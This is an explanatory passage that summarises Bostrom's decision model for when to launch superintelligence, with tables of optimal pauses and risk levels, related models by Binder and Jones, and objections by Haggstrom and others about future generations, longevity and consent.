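| Years until superintelligence is possible | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
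|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

A long development period can therefore replace part of a deliberate pause, but only if safety research advances during it. Suppose the starting risk is 50 per cent and difficulty delays the launch by ten years. If safety research makes no progress, the chance that a person alive today reaches the good outcome falls from 50 to 39 per cent, because many people die before the launch. If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the chance rises to 55 per cent, and at 10 per cent a year it rises to 64 per cent.

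Short delays reduce the risk only slightly at these rates. In the earlier examples, superhuman AI would arrive 0.9 to 3.4 years later if the difficulty had been underestimated tenfold. If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, a 50 per cent risk would drop to 48 per cent after the shorter delay and 42 per cent after the longer one.

The cause of the difficulty matters as well. If chips are scarce, safety researchers also have fewer experiments to learn from. If a new idea is missing, they can keep studying existing systems, but accumulating hardware could make the eventual transition more abrupt. Bostrom warns that a deliberate pause could have the same effect if chips and algorithms kept improving during it.

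If the decision-maker in Bostrom's model can also choose how long development takes, the best choice is often to shorten it. Suppose development would normally take 20 years, the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety improves by 5 per cent a year. The best plan is then to build superintelligence immediately, if possible, and launch it after a 1.3-year pause, at a risk of 26 per cent. Taking the full 20 years and pausing for 11 months would reduce the risk to 10 per cent, but 41 per cent of the people alive today would die before the launch. Someone who cared only about whether humanity survived would choose the slower plan.

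### Counting future generations

In an earlier model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites, the goal is humanity's survival. The condition for launching is the same, except that m is now the yearly risk of human extinction from something other than AI, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. With s at 10 per cent and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the results are very different.

| What the decision-maker wants to protect | m | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
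|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Humanity, in a very dangerous world | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Humanity, in a safer world | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

The best delay therefore depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined. If the other risks are larger, an AI that could protect people against them is worth having sooner.

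Future generations would also lose something if a better world arrived later, but Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that even very long delays could in theory be justified if they made extinction less likely. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. This does not contradict Bostrom's 2026 conclusion, which differs because he counts different people.

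*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* questions whether an AI catastrophe is comparable to an asteroid that destroys humanity. An asteroid would prevent any later civilisation, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity might build one. The argument for a very long delay must therefore also assume that an AI civilisation would be worth much less than ours.

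Faster progress might also protect future generations. According to Bostrom, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in 2020 that humanity can already build extremely destructive technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this dangerous period, even if it increased the risk for a time.

### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

Charles Jones studied a similar choice in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the AI should run depends strongly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

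Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and people today value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. The planner wants to maximise the probability of survival multiplied by people's well-being when the AI stops.

- If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 per cent risk of extinction. Consumption would rise about 55-fold.
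- If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. Even unlimited consumption could raise well-being by only a sixth, which is too little to justify a large risk.

Longer lives are a better reason to take risks than higher consumption, because extra years need not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. Bostrom reports that the acceptable total risk in Jones's model is much higher if AI also reduces mortality. This helps explain why Bostrom's own model, in which a safe launch adds over a thousand years to people's lives, can justify such high risks.

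### Objections to counting only existing people

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. Bostrom has replied that he does not claim a moral view that excludes them is right, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying for that reason. He also points out that voters and governments usually give little weight to people in the distant future. But giving them less weight is different from being indifferent to extinction.

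Even a modest concern for later generations has a large effect, because waiting somewhat longer than is best for existing people reduces their own chance of reaching the good outcome only slightly but makes extinction much less likely. In the example with s at 10 per cent and m at 2.5 per cent, people would normally wait 9 years and launch at a risk of 20 per cent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their own chance of reaching the good outcome, they could wait 19 years and launch at a risk of 7 per cent.

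Critics also point to Bostrom's remark that his risk figure could stand for the share of humanity that dies. The "now or never" calculation would then give the same result whether everyone faced a 97 per cent risk of death or 97 per cent of people were certain to die and the rest lived very long lives. Most people would find the second case abhorrent. Bostrom has replied that killing some people to benefit others may be morally different from allowing a risky technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The comparison still shows that expected years of life alone cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable.

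### Longer lives without superintelligence

Much of the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence being the only way to extend life greatly within the next few decades. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would justify waiting longer, even before it arrived, if people knew it was coming. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality falls to the level he expects after a safe launch. With a lower discount rate of 1.5 per cent, it rises to 14.9 years.

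Critics object that Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a longevity treatment is. He has replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He considers this possible speedup another reason to pause as late as possible. Critics have also suggested preserving people's brains after death so that later technology might revive them. Bostrom thinks current methods may already be good enough, but very few people use them and the social obstacles are large.

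### Unequal interests and consent

The best waiting time varies from person to person. With s at 10 per cent and a starting risk of 50 per cent, someone with a life expectancy of ten more years should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 more years should want to wait 12.5 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or unhappy have less to lose from an early launch, so he argues that the best date is probably earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off.

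People also care about each other. An old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, and the grandchild may prefer an earlier one for the sake of the grandparent. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. His argument covers only people alive today, so it doesn't account for a wish for humanity to continue.

Haggstrom doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the American poll on superintelligence that Roussel and colleagues cite is consistent with his view. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, but he doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban.

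Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper. A rule based on average life expectancy can justify a launch that most people oppose, and it gives people who would rather wait no way to refuse the risk. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Haggstrom considers this a way to avoid responsibility for conclusions that could encourage companies to hurry.
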